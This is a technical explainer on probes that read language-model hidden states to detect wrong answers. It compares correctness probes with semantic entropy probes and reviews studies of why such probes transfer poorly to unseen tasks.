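# Why correctness probes transfer poorly to unseen tasks, and when semantic uncertainty is a better probing target

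## What are correctness probes and semantic entropy probes, and how is each trained?

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a neural network's internal activations. For large language models, the most useful property to predict is whether an answer is wrong. Language models write false answers, which researchers often call hallucinations, as fluently as true ones, so a user who sees only the text may be unable to tell them apart. A probe can warn the user with little extra computation because it uses activations the model already computes.

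A correctness probe, also called an accuracy probe or truthfulness probe, is trained on labels that mark each of the model's past answers as right or wrong. A semantic entropy probe is trained on a measure of how much the meaning of the model's answers varies when it answers the same question several times. Correctness probes often do well on the kind of question in their training data but poorly on unseen tasks, meaning datasets or question types absent from that data. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced semantic entropy probes and found that they transferred better to unseen tasks. The paper offers two possible reasons. Correctness probes may learn features specific to their training task, or correctness labels, which come from outside the model, may be noisy and hard to predict from its internals.

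### Hidden states, layers and token positions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, using information from that position and the ones before it. A hidden state is the vector at one token after one layer. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) defines it as the state of the residual stream (the running vector to which each layer adds its output) just after a given layer.

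The hidden state $h_p^l(x)$ is a vector of $d$ numbers at layer $l$ and token position $p$ for the question $x$. Llama-2-7B, one of the models in the 2024 experiments, has 32 layers and $d = 4{,}096$, while Llama-2-70B has 80 layers and $d = 8{,}192$. A twenty-token answer from Llama-2-7B therefore has 640 hidden states, and whoever trains a probe has to choose among them.

The probe's position matters because a hidden state can reflect only the text up to its own token. The state at the last token of the question can reflect only the question, while the state at the last token of the answer can reflect both the question and the answer. Kossen and colleagues tried both positions. A probe at the end of the question works before the model has written anything, so a system could decline to answer with very little computation. However, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues,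 2024) points out that the model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another, and a probe that reads only the question cannot distinguish the two attempts.

Orgad and colleagues also tried probing the exact answer tokens, which they define as the tokens that, if altered, would change whether the answer is correct. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", these are the tokens of "Hartford". Another option is to average the hidden states over the whole answer, which *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) does by default.

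### Logistic regression on a hidden state

Most of these probes are linear, and the usual kind is a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into a probability:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w^\top h + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}$$

Here $w$ is a vector of $d$ weights and $b$ is the constant. Training means choosing $w$ and $b$ to minimise a loss over the $n$ training examples, each of which has a label $y_i$ of 0 or 1:

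$$L(w,b) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\,y_i \log \hat{y}_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-\hat{y}_i)\Big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The sum is the cross-entropy loss. It is small when the probe assigns high probability to the observed labels, and it grows without limit as the probability assigned to any observed label approaches zero. The last term, an L2 penalty of strength $\lambda$, discourages large weights. The language model does not change during training.

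The penalty matters because the probes have few training examples. Kossen and colleagues used 2,000 for short answers and 1,000 for sentence-length answers, both fewer than the number of dimensions in a Llama-2-7B hidden state. With so few examples, a linear classifier can nearly always fit its training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. A good fit is therefore very weak evidence that a probe has found anything, so the probe has to be tested on new questions.

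*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne et al., 2025) uses a still simpler linear probe. Training it means averaging the hidden states that precede correct answers, averaging those that precede incorrect ones, and taking the difference. This difference is a direction in the space of hidden states, and a new question's score is how far its hidden state lies along that direction. Training on 160 examples gave robust performance, and training on 2,560 matched the performance from the full set of 48,540 trivia questions.

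### Training a correctness probe

Correctness probes go back at least to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), which attached an extra output to a language model, sampled 30 answers to each question, and trained the output with a cross-entropy loss to predict whether the model would know the answer. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) simplified the method into something close to today's standard by leaving the language model unchanged and fitting a logistic regression to its final hidden state.

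1. **Ask.** Take a dataset of questions that come with reference answers, such as the trivia collection TriviaQA, and put each question to the model.
2. **Answer.** Let the model answer, usually by greedy decoding, in which it picks the most probable token at every step.
3. **Grade.** Compare the answer with the reference and record a correctness label, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong.
4. **Store.** Save the hidden state at the chosen layer and token position.
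5. **Fit.** Train the logistic regression to predict the labels from the hidden states.

The labels apply only to one model. A different model would get different questions right, so it needs its own labels and probe.

Grading leaves more room for choice than any other step. For answers of a few words, Farquhar and colleagues computed the F1 score, which measures the overlap between the words of the answer and those of the reference, and counted anything above 0.5 as correct. This threshold can reject correct answers written as full sentences. "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford" scores only about 0.33 against the reference "Hartford", because most of its words are not in the reference. For sentences, they therefore gave GPT-4 the question, the reference and the answer, and asked whether the answer meant the same as the reference. Kossen and colleagues also graded short answers by F1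 and sentences with a language model. Code can be graded more strictly. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) labels each of the model's programs by whether it passed the unit tests for its task. Graders make mistakes, which become errors in the labels.

Training a probe also requires choosing a layer. Orgad and colleagues pick the one that performs best on validation data, separately for each token position. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 TriviaQA questions just for choosing the layer. They found that probes on early layers perform poorly and that performance levels off around the middle of the network.

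### Semantic entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. A language model assigns a probability to every possible string of tokens, so entropy can be computed over strings. This can overstate the model's uncertainty about the answer, because strings with the same meaning count as different outcomes. For example, a model that always answers Paris would look uncertain if it varied its phrasing between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris".

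Semantic entropy is the entropy over the meanings of a model's answers. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced the three steps that later work uses to compute it: sampling several answers, clustering those with the same meaning, and computing the entropy over the clusters.

Kossen and colleagues sample ten answers at temperature 1. Temperature controls how random the sampling is. Close to 0, the model nearly always picks the most likely token, while at 1 it samples tokens in proportion to the probabilities it has computed, though here the least likely tokens are excluded.

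The clustering is based on entailment: one statement entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. Two answers go into the same cluster if each entails the other in the context of the question. The context is needed because "Paris" entails nothing until one knows that the question was about the capital of France. An algorithm takes the answers in turn, compares each with one member of every existing cluster, and starts a new cluster if none matches. A second language model checks for entailment. Kossen and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small model specialised for this task, for short answers and GPT-3.5 for sentences.

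Requiring entailment in both directions can be too strict. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The model answered 1998 in some samples and 1 October 1998 in others. Entailment holds only from the full date to the year, so the samples fell into separate clusters and the model looked uncertain even though its answers were consistent.

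In theory the probability of a meaning is the total probability of all the strings that express it. Nobody can enumerate those strings, so Kossen and colleagues use the discrete version of semantic entropy, which simply counts. If $N$ samples fall into $K$ clusters, and cluster $k$ contains $n_k$ of them, then

$$H_{\mathrm{SE}}(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N}\,\log\frac{n_k}{N}$$

Kossen and colleagues divide by $K$, the number of clusters, whereas the formula here divides by $N$, the number of samples. Their $K$ appears to be a slip, because the shares would not add up to 1, and Farquhar and colleagues divide by the number of samples when they define the same quantity.

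Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times, and six answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

The entropy is in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. It would have been 0 if all ten answers had agreed in meaning, and $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, the maximum for ten samples, if all ten had differed.

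### Training a semantic entropy probe

Computing semantic entropy requires generating ten extra answers to each question and running entailment checks, which takes a lot of compute if done for every query. Kossen and colleagues proposed doing this only during training, then using a probe to predict the result for new queries.

For each training question, the model first produces one answer by greedy decoding, and a hidden state from that run is stored. The model then generates the ten samples, which are used only to compute the semantic entropy for the label. The probe takes the stored hidden state as input and learns to predict from that single run whether ten further answers would differ in meaning.

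Entropy is a number and logistic regression wants a yes or no, so a threshold $\gamma$ has to divide high values from low ones. Kossen and colleagues choose the threshold that makes the two groups as tight as possible:

$$\gamma^* = \arg\min_{\gamma}\ \sum_{j:\,H_j<\gamma}\big(H_j-\bar{H}_{\mathrm{low}}\big)^2 + \sum_{j:\,H_j\ge\gamma}\big(H_j-\bar{H}_{\mathrm{high}}\big)^2$$

$H_j$ is the semantic entropy of question $j$, and $\bar{H}_{\mathrm{low}}$ and $\bar{H}_{\mathrm{high}}$ are the average entropies of the low and high groups. Suppose five questions have entropies 0, 0, 0.90, 1.61 and 2.30. The total squared distance is about 0.8 with a cut between 0.90 and 1.61, about 1.0 with a cut just below 0.90, and about 1.8 with a cut just above 1.61. The best threshold therefore puts the Australia question, at 0.90, in the low group. If the training set had contained only the first three questions,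 0.90 would have counted as high. A question's label depends on the other questions in the set, so the same entropy can be labeled differently when a probe moves from one dataset to another.

The exact rule for splitting the questions seems to matter little. Kossen and colleagues also tried two equal halves, which did only slightly worse. In some experiments with sentence-length answers, they dropped training questions between the 55th and 80th percentiles of entropy to give the probe a clearer signal. This helped slightly.

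The semantic entropy probe uses the same logistic regression as before, with high entropy labeled 1. For a new question, it returns the probability that semantic entropy is high, without sampling or using an entailment model.

### How researchers score the two probes

Both probes are used to detect wrong answers, and they are usually scored by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of wrong answers a detector catches against the share of right answers it flags by mistake, as the threshold for flagging is lowered. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0.

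If two wrong answers score 0.8 and 0.4, and two right ones score 0.5 and 0.1, there are four pairs to compare. The wrong answer scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so we can use it to compare a probe that outputs a probability of high entropy with one that outputs a probability of error, even though the two probabilities are on different scales.

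The choice of token position affects AUROC. On TriviaQA with Mistral-7b-instruct, Orgad and colleagues' correctness probe reached 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.71 at the last generated token and 0.85 at the exact answer. A simple baseline can be a better point of comparison than 0.5, the AUROC of random guessing. In the study of code correctness, prompt length alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.657, while the probe reached 0.881.

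Papers report two AUROCs for semantic entropy probes that are easy to confuse. The first measures how well the probe predicts high entropy, and Kossen and colleagues found values between 0.7 and 0.95. The second measures how well the same output detects wrong answers, and only this one is comparable with a correctness probe's score. The two can differ more when entropy is a weaker predictor of error. Even when computed in full from all ten samples, semantic entropy detects wrong answers imperfectly. Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.790 for this across 30 combinations of model and task.

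### Where the labels come from

The two probes can be trained almost identically except for their labels. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. Their probes are both logistic regressions with the same penalty, trained on the same questions and using the last token before the answer begins, but each uses the layer that works best for it. The probes in Kossen and colleagues' 2024 comparison were a little less closely matched. For the summary results, each probe used the concatenated hidden states of five adjacent layers, chosen separately for each probe. On Llama-2-7B, the semantic entropy probe used layers 28 to 32 and the correctness probe used layers 18 to 22.

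A correctness label requires a reference answer or a test, and a grader to apply it. Changing the reference can flip the label even when the hidden state stays the same. A semantic entropy label requires only the model's own samples and a judgement about which of them mean the same thing. A separate entailment model makes this judgement, but it does not need the correct answer, so researchers can produce these labels for questions that nobody has answered. However, the label carries no information about truth. If six samples had been "Sydney" and three "Canberra", the entropy would still have been 0.90, and if all ten had been "Sydney", it would have been 0.

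## How much do correctness probes lose on unseen tasks, and what changes the loss?

On an unseen task, a correctness probe often detects errors less well than the probability the model gave its own answer, a score that needs no training. The probe's drop in performance varies widely between studies. It tends to be larger when the new task is less like the training data, and smaller when the training data are varied. The choice of layer and token also affects the drop, even where it makes little difference on the training task.

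### Conflicting results in 2024

Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. The datasets included trivia, mathematics problems, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and sentences in which the model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The probes rarely did better on an unseen dataset than an untrained baseline, the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens. (A logit is the raw score that the model converts into a token's probability.) Most of the probes' AUROCs on unseen datasets were above 0.5, but subtracting the baseline's score left little improvement.

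The scoring favored the probes, which makes this failure stronger evidence of poor transfer. Orgad and colleagues used the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC. A probe with an AUROC of 0.35, which ranked a new dataset's answers mostly the wrong way round, therefore scored 0.65. Someone without labels for the new task could not know that the probe's output needed reversing. They also picked the layer and token that worked best on the dataset they were testing on, which again requires labels from the new task.

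Some probes still outperformed logits on unseen datasets, mostly when the training and test datasets called for similar skills. Probes transferred among three datasets that require recalling facts (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and a set of questions about film roles), and among three that require common-sense reasoning. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several skill-specific signals of truthfulness and no universal one. They could not explain why transfer from TriviaQA to mathematics was asymmetric.

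Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They asked whether a single hyperplane, the flat boundary where a linear probe's output switches from false to true, could work for every task. They first reproduced the failure with a logistic regression probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probe classified 82% of TruthfulQA answers correctly but only 54% of answers from eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%.

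They then trained on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested on the same eight datasets, which came from three kinds of task left out of training. Accuracy on Llama-2-7B-chat rose to about 70%, compared with 65% from asking the model whether each answer was right and 61% from a cut-off on the answer's probability. On Mistral-7B, the better of their two probes reached 77%. Ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800, so variety mattered more than quantity. The logistic regression still lost accuracy on the unseen tasks, scoring 69%, compared with 79% when its training data also included examples from the test datasets.

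The most obvious difference between the two studies is that Orgad and colleagues trained each probe on one dataset, while Liu and colleagues trained on dozens. Orgad and colleagues also tested whether probes could find errors in answers the model had written, whereas Liu and colleagues gave the model ready-made right and wrong answers to read. They took the wrong answers from multiple-choice options or had GPT-4 write convincing falsehoods. Judging ready-made answers may be easier, because a model can recognise some falsehoods that it would never produce, and because invented answers may differ in style from reference answers.

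The baselines are also hard to compare. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy, which requires a cut-off between "true" and "false", and for unseen tasks they set the probability baseline's cut-off on other tasks. A cut-off that works for two-word answers may work poorly for summaries, even if the probabilities rank the answers well within each dataset. Orgad and colleagues' logit baseline avoided this problem because they measured AUROC, which needs no cut-off. Even with a cut-off set on other tasks, Liu and colleagues' probability baseline beat both probes on one of the eight datasets, a test of choosing plausible causes and effects, with 72.5% accuracy against 71% and 62%.

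### ProbeDrift and its five degrees of shift

Stacey and colleagues surveyed work on probes since 2024 and found that no two papers had tested on the same combination of unseen datasets. They built a common test, ProbeDrift, and trained more than 2,000 probes with it. Every probe in the main comparison had 1,800 training examples, so that only the source of the examples varied. To test a probe on TriviaQA, for instance, they trained it on one of five sets:

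1. 1,800 examples from TriviaQA itself (in-distribution).
2. 200 examples from each of nine other datasets, some for question answering and some for summarisation (leave-one-out).
3. 1,800 examples from a single dataset for the same task, the medical questions of MedQUAD.
4. 600 examples from each of three summarisation datasets.
5. 1,800 examples from a single summarisation dataset, SamSum, which consists of chat conversations.

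For tests on summarisation, the two tasks swap roles. Three of the six test datasets (SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA) have short answers, averaging two words. The other three have long answers, averaging 37 words. They are PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, and the news summarisation datasets XSum and CNN/DailyMail.

The main grader, AlignScore, gives each answer a mark between 0 and 1 for its consistency with the reference. AUROC needs yes-or-no labels, so Stacey and colleagues used the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) instead. To compute it, one discards answers one at a time, starting with the one the detector rates as most uncertain, and plots the average quality of the answers that remain. A good detector discards the bad answers first, so the curve rises quickly. The PRR compares the area under this curve with the areas for random discarding and for an oracle that always discards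 the worst remaining answer:

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{detector}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

A PRR of 1 matches the oracle, 0 is chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. In the earlier example, the two wrong answers scored 0.8 and 0.4 and the two right ones scored 0.5 and 0.1, which gave an AUROC of 0.75. The average quality is 0.50 with all four answers, then 0.67, 0.50 and 1.00 as the highest-scored remaining answer is discarded each time. The mean height of this curve is about 0.667, compared with 0.792 for the oracle's curve and 0.500 for the random one. The PRR is therefore (0.667 − 0.500) / (0.792 − 0.500), or about 0.57. A PRR of 0.57 is respectable, although an AUROC of 0.57 would be barely better than guessing, because the two metrics use different scales.

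The main baseline in ProbeDrift is the probability the model assigned to its whole answer. For an answer $y$ with $T$ tokens, this is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question $x$ and the tokens before it:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Maximum sequence probability measures confidence by multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens, so an answer whose three tokens had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 gets a confidence of 0.68. It requires no labels or training.

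The main probe is SAPLMA, a small four-layer neural network that reads the hidden states from one layer of the language model, averaged over the answer's tokens. Its PRRs for Llama-3.1-8B, each averaged over three test datasets, were as follows.

| Detector | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
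| **Short answers** | | | | | |
| Probe, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Probe, last layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Sequence probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| **Long answers** | | | | | |
| Probe, middle layer | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Probe, last layer | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Sequence probability | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

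On short answers, the middle-layer probe beat sequence probability only when its training data came from the test dataset. It fell behind with leave-one-out training, and in the three harder settings it kept between 41% and 56% of its in-distribution score. The probe's results were worse on Gemma-2-9B, where its score fell from 0.58 in-distribution to 0.35 with leave-one-out training and to between 0.11 and 0.30 in the harder settings. Sequence probability scored 0.64 on that model, higher than even the probe's in-distribution score.

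Stacey and colleagues tested eleven trained detectors, including some that use the model's attention patterns. On short answers, only one beat sequence probability in any unseen setting, scoring 0.59 against sequence probability's 0.57 for Llama with leave-one-out training. The same detector fell to −0.14 when it was trained on a single dataset for the same task.

The baseline's scores are constant across each row because it has no training data that could differ from the test data. Semantic entropy computed in full from samples is constant for the same reason. It scored 0.51 on Llama's short answers, below sequence probability but above the middle-layer probe in all four unseen settings. A correctness probe therefore has to make up for its transfer loss to compete with either method.

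The five settings are not cleanly ordered by difficulty. The middle-layer probe did worse after training on another question-answering dataset (0.26) than after training on summarisation (0.35 and 0.32). Most of this gap comes from CoQA, where the probe scored 0.03 after training on MedQUAD and 0.33 after training on three summarisation datasets. CoQA may be more like summarisation than it appears, because in both tasks the model works from a given text. The researchers acknowledge that their settings mix changes in topic, answer length, difficulty and variety.

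No method worked well on long answers outside the training distribution. Length does not seem to explain the baseline's failure. The baseline multiplies token probabilities, which makes every long answer look improbable, but perplexity corrects for length and still scored only 0.03 on Llama's long answers. Full semantic entropy scored 0.04. Part of the probe's sharp drop may come from the grader, since the probe scored somewhat higher on unseen tasks when a language model judged the answers.

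The main results come from a single training run for each probe, so small differences between them mean little. Repeating some of the experiments with five random seeds gave the middle-layer probe an average of 0.22 (standard deviation 0.05) after training on a different task, compared with 0.30 in the single run. The drop from its in-distribution score of 0.58 over the same seeds is far larger than this variation.

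More data of the same kind did not reliably help. With four times as many training examples, the leave-one-out score on a reduced set of tests rose from 0.36 to 0.40. The score after training on a different task fell from 0.30 to 0.17 with twice the data, but was 0.32 with four times the data. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' findings on variety and quantity.

Hidden states still carry information about correctness when the task changes, but the relationship between the two appears to change. Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes could do well on each dataset when trained afresh on it. To show the change in the relationship, they used regression to compress Llama's hidden states into the two dimensions that best predicted the grader's marks on the training data. On TriviaQA, the regression's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the marks when it was fitted to TriviaQA,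 and 0.27 when it was fitted to summarisation. On PubMedQA, the correlation fell from 0.35 to −0.09.

### Layers, tokens and the way the probe learns

Probing the middle layer instead of the last helps more on unseen tasks than on the training task. Stacey and colleagues compared layers on six models, using SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA as test datasets. In-distribution, probes on the middle layer had an average PRR of 0.59, compared with 0.55 for the last layer. After training on a different task, they averaged 0.20 and 0.05. Probes on early layers did poorly everywhere. For one model, Qwen-2.5-3B, however, the best layer was eight above the middle.

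The choice of token shows the same pattern. Probes on the average of the answer's hidden states and probes on its last token scored almost the same in-distribution (0.59 and 0.57) and the same with leave-one-out training (0.27). When trained on a different task, the averaging probes scored 0.20 and the last-token probes 0.08. For Llama and Gemma, probes on a randomly chosen answer token did about as well on unseen tasks as probes on the last token, though much worse in-distribution. A plausible reason is that the last token's hidden state contains a lot of information about how answers in a particular dataset end, which averaging dilutes.

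Most researchers choose a probe's layer and token by validation on the training task, where these differences do not appear. A probe can therefore look well designed and still be a poor choice for new tasks.

The size of the probe mattered much less. Networks of two to five layers, and small transformers reading the same hidden states, all lost similar amounts. Linear probes depended on how Stacey and colleagues fitted them. Averaged over Llama and Gemma, the scores were:

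| Probe on middle-layer hidden states | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer network (SAPLMA) | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Linear, gradient descent | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Linear, exact solution | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Linear, exact solution with a penalty on large weights | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Linear, exact solution after reducing the dimensions | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

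Gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps, while the exact solution is the set of weights with the smallest error on the training data. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, those weights also fit chance patterns in the training data. The scores are consistent with this explanation, because both ways of constraining the exact solution improved its transfer.

### Combining a probe with output probabilities

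If probes work best near their training data and sequence probability works equally well everywhere, a system could use both. Stacey and colleagues propose a method called Hybrid Back-Off, which relies more on sequence probability as an input becomes less familiar. It measures familiarity by Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the average training example, scaled so that a deviation counts for more in directions where the training examples vary little. The method ranks the new input's distance among those of the $N$ training examples and divides the rank by $N+1$, which gives a number $R$ between 0 and 1. The weights are then

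$$w_{\text{baseline}} = \begin{cases} R + 0.5 & \text{if } R \le 0.5 \\ 1 & \text{if } R > 0.5 \end{cases} \qquad\quad w_{\text{probe}} = 1 - w_{\text{baseline}}$$

An input closer to the average than 90% of the training examples has $R = 0.1$, so the baseline gets a weight of 0.6 and the probe 0.4. When an input is farther from the average than half of the training examples, the probe's weight is zero. If new inputs came from the training distribution, $R$ would be spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, and the probe's average weight would be only one eighth.

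Even so, this small contribution helps near the training data. On Llama's short answers, Hybrid Back-Off scored 0.66 in-distribution and 0.61 with leave-one-out training, against 0.57 for sequence probability alone. In the three harder settings it scored exactly 0.57, because it had backed off entirely to sequence probability. This avoids the loss from a probe that transfers badly but doesn't improve the probe's transfer. On Gemma, the method scored 0.61 with leave-one-out training, slightly below the baseline's 0.64. On long answers it was a poor choice even in-distribution, because it backs off to a baseline that doesn't work there. On Llama it scored 0.20, while the probe alone scored 0.32. The method also needs a whole batch of inputs, because it combines the two scores by their ranks within the batch.

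A simpler method is to give the probe the output probabilities as extra inputs and learn how to weight them during training. Ha and Vo (2025) tried this with Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*. Their probe was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs were the 4,096 values of one middle-layer hidden state, plus four or five "data-agnostic" features, such as token probabilities and entropies, which mean the same thing on any task.

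Without the added features, their probes transferred much like those of Orgad and colleagues. On Llama-2-7B, a probe trained on MMLU's exam questions had an AUROC of 0.67 on RACE, a reading-comprehension test, compared with 0.75 for a probe trained on RACE. On SWAG, which tests common sense about everyday situations, the MMLU probe had an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.78 for a probe trained on SWAG. All three datasets use multiple-choice questions answered with a single letter, so a change in answer format cannot explain the loss.

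Adding the features improved transfer in most cases and harmed it in others. Ha and Vo examined how much the forest relied on each input and found that in some of the failures it gave the added features too little weight. They tried to correct this by keeping only the 300 hidden-state numbers most correlated with the labels, but the added features still did not help consistently. The forest learns its weighting on the training task, where hidden states predict correctness very well and a few probabilities add little, and that data contains no sign that hidden states will be less reliable elsewhere. One of the trained detectors in ProbeDrift took sequence probability as an extra input, and on Llama's short answers its score fell from 0.60 in-distribution to 0.05 after training on a single dataset for the same task. Hybrid Back-Off avoids the problem because it sets its weights by a fixed rule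 instead of learning them from the training labels.

### Replacing hidden states with a few summary numbers

Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, compared 19 kinds of probe input under matched conditions on seven datasets in three groups: short-answer, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. In their results, "same task" means testing on a different dataset from the same group, and "cross-task" means testing on a dataset from another group. They trained linear probes on about 800 examples from each dataset. The AUROCs below are for Qwen-3-8B.

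| Input to the probe | Unseen dataset, same task | Unseen dataset, cross-task |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratio | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Hidden states averaged over tokens and layers | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Hidden state of the last token at the last layer | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Average probability of the top token | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Entropy of the token probabilities | 0.39 | 0.42 |

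The lookback ratio measures how much each attention head attends to the question compared with the answer so far. It was the best probe input when the new dataset was similar in kind to the training data, but it was nearly useless on a different kind of dataset. Performance on a different kind of dataset also dropped with hidden states, though by less, and barely dropped with internal variance.

Internal variance consists of just three numbers. One is the entropy of the token probabilities, averaged over the answer. The other two describe how much the hidden state changes from layer to layer. Circular variance, for example, measures how far the layers disagree in direction. With $\bar{h}_l$ as the average hidden state of the answer at layer $l$, and $L$ layers above the initial embedding, it is

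$$1 - \left\lVert \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L} \frac{\bar{h}_l}{\lVert \bar{h}_l \rVert} \right\rVert$$

This is 0 if the vector points the same way at every layer, and it approaches 1 if the directions cancel out. A probe with three inputs has few ways to fit the peculiarities of a dataset, which is probably why it transfers well. But it does worse in-domain, where internal variance had an average AUROC of 0.76 over five models, compared with 0.83 for averaged hidden states. Its advantage is also not universal. When Srey and colleagues repeated the transfer tests on Gemma-3-12B, summary features again generally held up better than hidden states, but the ranking of individual features changed considerably.

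A linear probe on a single number can only keep the ranking that number gives or reverse it, depending on the sign of its weight. Srey and colleagues found that probes given only a measure of variation between layers sometimes ranked the same answers in nearly opposite orders when trained on different datasets. The average AUROC of 0.42 in the entropy row suggests that the entropy probes also tended to learn the wrong sign. Orgad and colleagues' scoring rule would have turned a result of 0.42 into 0.58.

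Srey and colleagues recommend linear probes because larger ones generally transferred worse. This seems to contradict ProbeDrift, in which Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes could be the less robust choice. The training method explains most of the disagreement. Srey and colleagues fitted their linear probes by gradient descent and stopped when performance on validation data no longer improved. Linear probes fitted by gradient descent in ProbeDrift also did about as well on unseen tasks as larger networks, and only the linear probes fitted with an exact solution did badly.

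The other conflict concerns output probabilities, which did best of all on unseen short answers in ProbeDrift but were close to guessing in the table above. Both papers use the term "maximum sequence probability", but they measure different things. ProbeDrift multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens and uses the result directly. Srey and colleagues average the probability of the most likely token at each position and pass the average to a trained probe. Many of their prompts also require the model to begin with a fixed phrase such as "Answer:", whose tokens are nearly certain whatever the answer is, so including them in the average weakens the signal. Training a probe may also hurt transfer, since probes that Stacey and colleagues trained on token probabilities alone transferred poorly too. Output probabilities seem to be a robust signal mainly when they are used directly, without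 training a probe on them.

A further experiment by Srey and colleagues supports this. They pooled about 7,000 short responses from all seven datasets, trained probes on them, and applied the probes to individual factual claims in longer texts about people, books, cities, inventions and other subjects. Averaged over eight subject areas, the AUROCs were:

| Detector | Qwen-3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
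|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last hidden state | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Probe on internal variance | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Token entropy, untrained | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy from five samples | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The hidden-state probe was trained on varied data, as Liu and colleagues recommend, though from seven datasets rather than 41. It was still the weakest detector, or tied for weakest, on every model. Token entropy, which had done so badly as the input to a trained probe, was among the better detectors when used directly. It is also one of the three parts of internal variance, and the two score almost the same, so entropy may account for most of internal variance's performance here.

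These scores are modest but clearly above chance, whereas almost every detector in ProbeDrift was close to chance on unseen long answers. A likely reason is that ProbeDrift gives one mark to a whole answer, which may contain both right and wrong statements. Srey and colleagues instead had a language model split each text into single claims and label each one true or false.

### Do "hallucination neurons" carry over?

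Another line of work looks for error signals in individual neurons instead of the whole hidden state. A neuron here is one unit in a layer's feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Gao and colleagues (2025) reported that fewer than 0.1% of these neurons are enough to predict when a model will give a false answer. They identified the neurons using TriviaQA, and the resulting detector also worked on related question-answering datasets.

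Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, applied the same method to more distant subjects and reached the opposite conclusion. They used 1,000 questions from each of six datasets covering trivia, legal rulings, financial news sentiment, school science, moral judgements and security flaws in code. They scored every neuron in each of five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters by multiplying its activation by the size of its output weights. They then trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which sets most weights to zero and so selects a few neurons. The average AUROC fell from 0.783 within a domain to 0.563 across domains (95% confidence interval 0.545 to 0.581).

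The code dataset makes the average somewhat hard to interpret. Detectors trained and tested on code reached only 0.585, so there was little to transfer, and ten of the thirty cross-domain pairs include code. But code cannot account for the whole result, because even if all ten of those pairs had scored exactly 0.5, the other twenty would have averaged only about 0.59.

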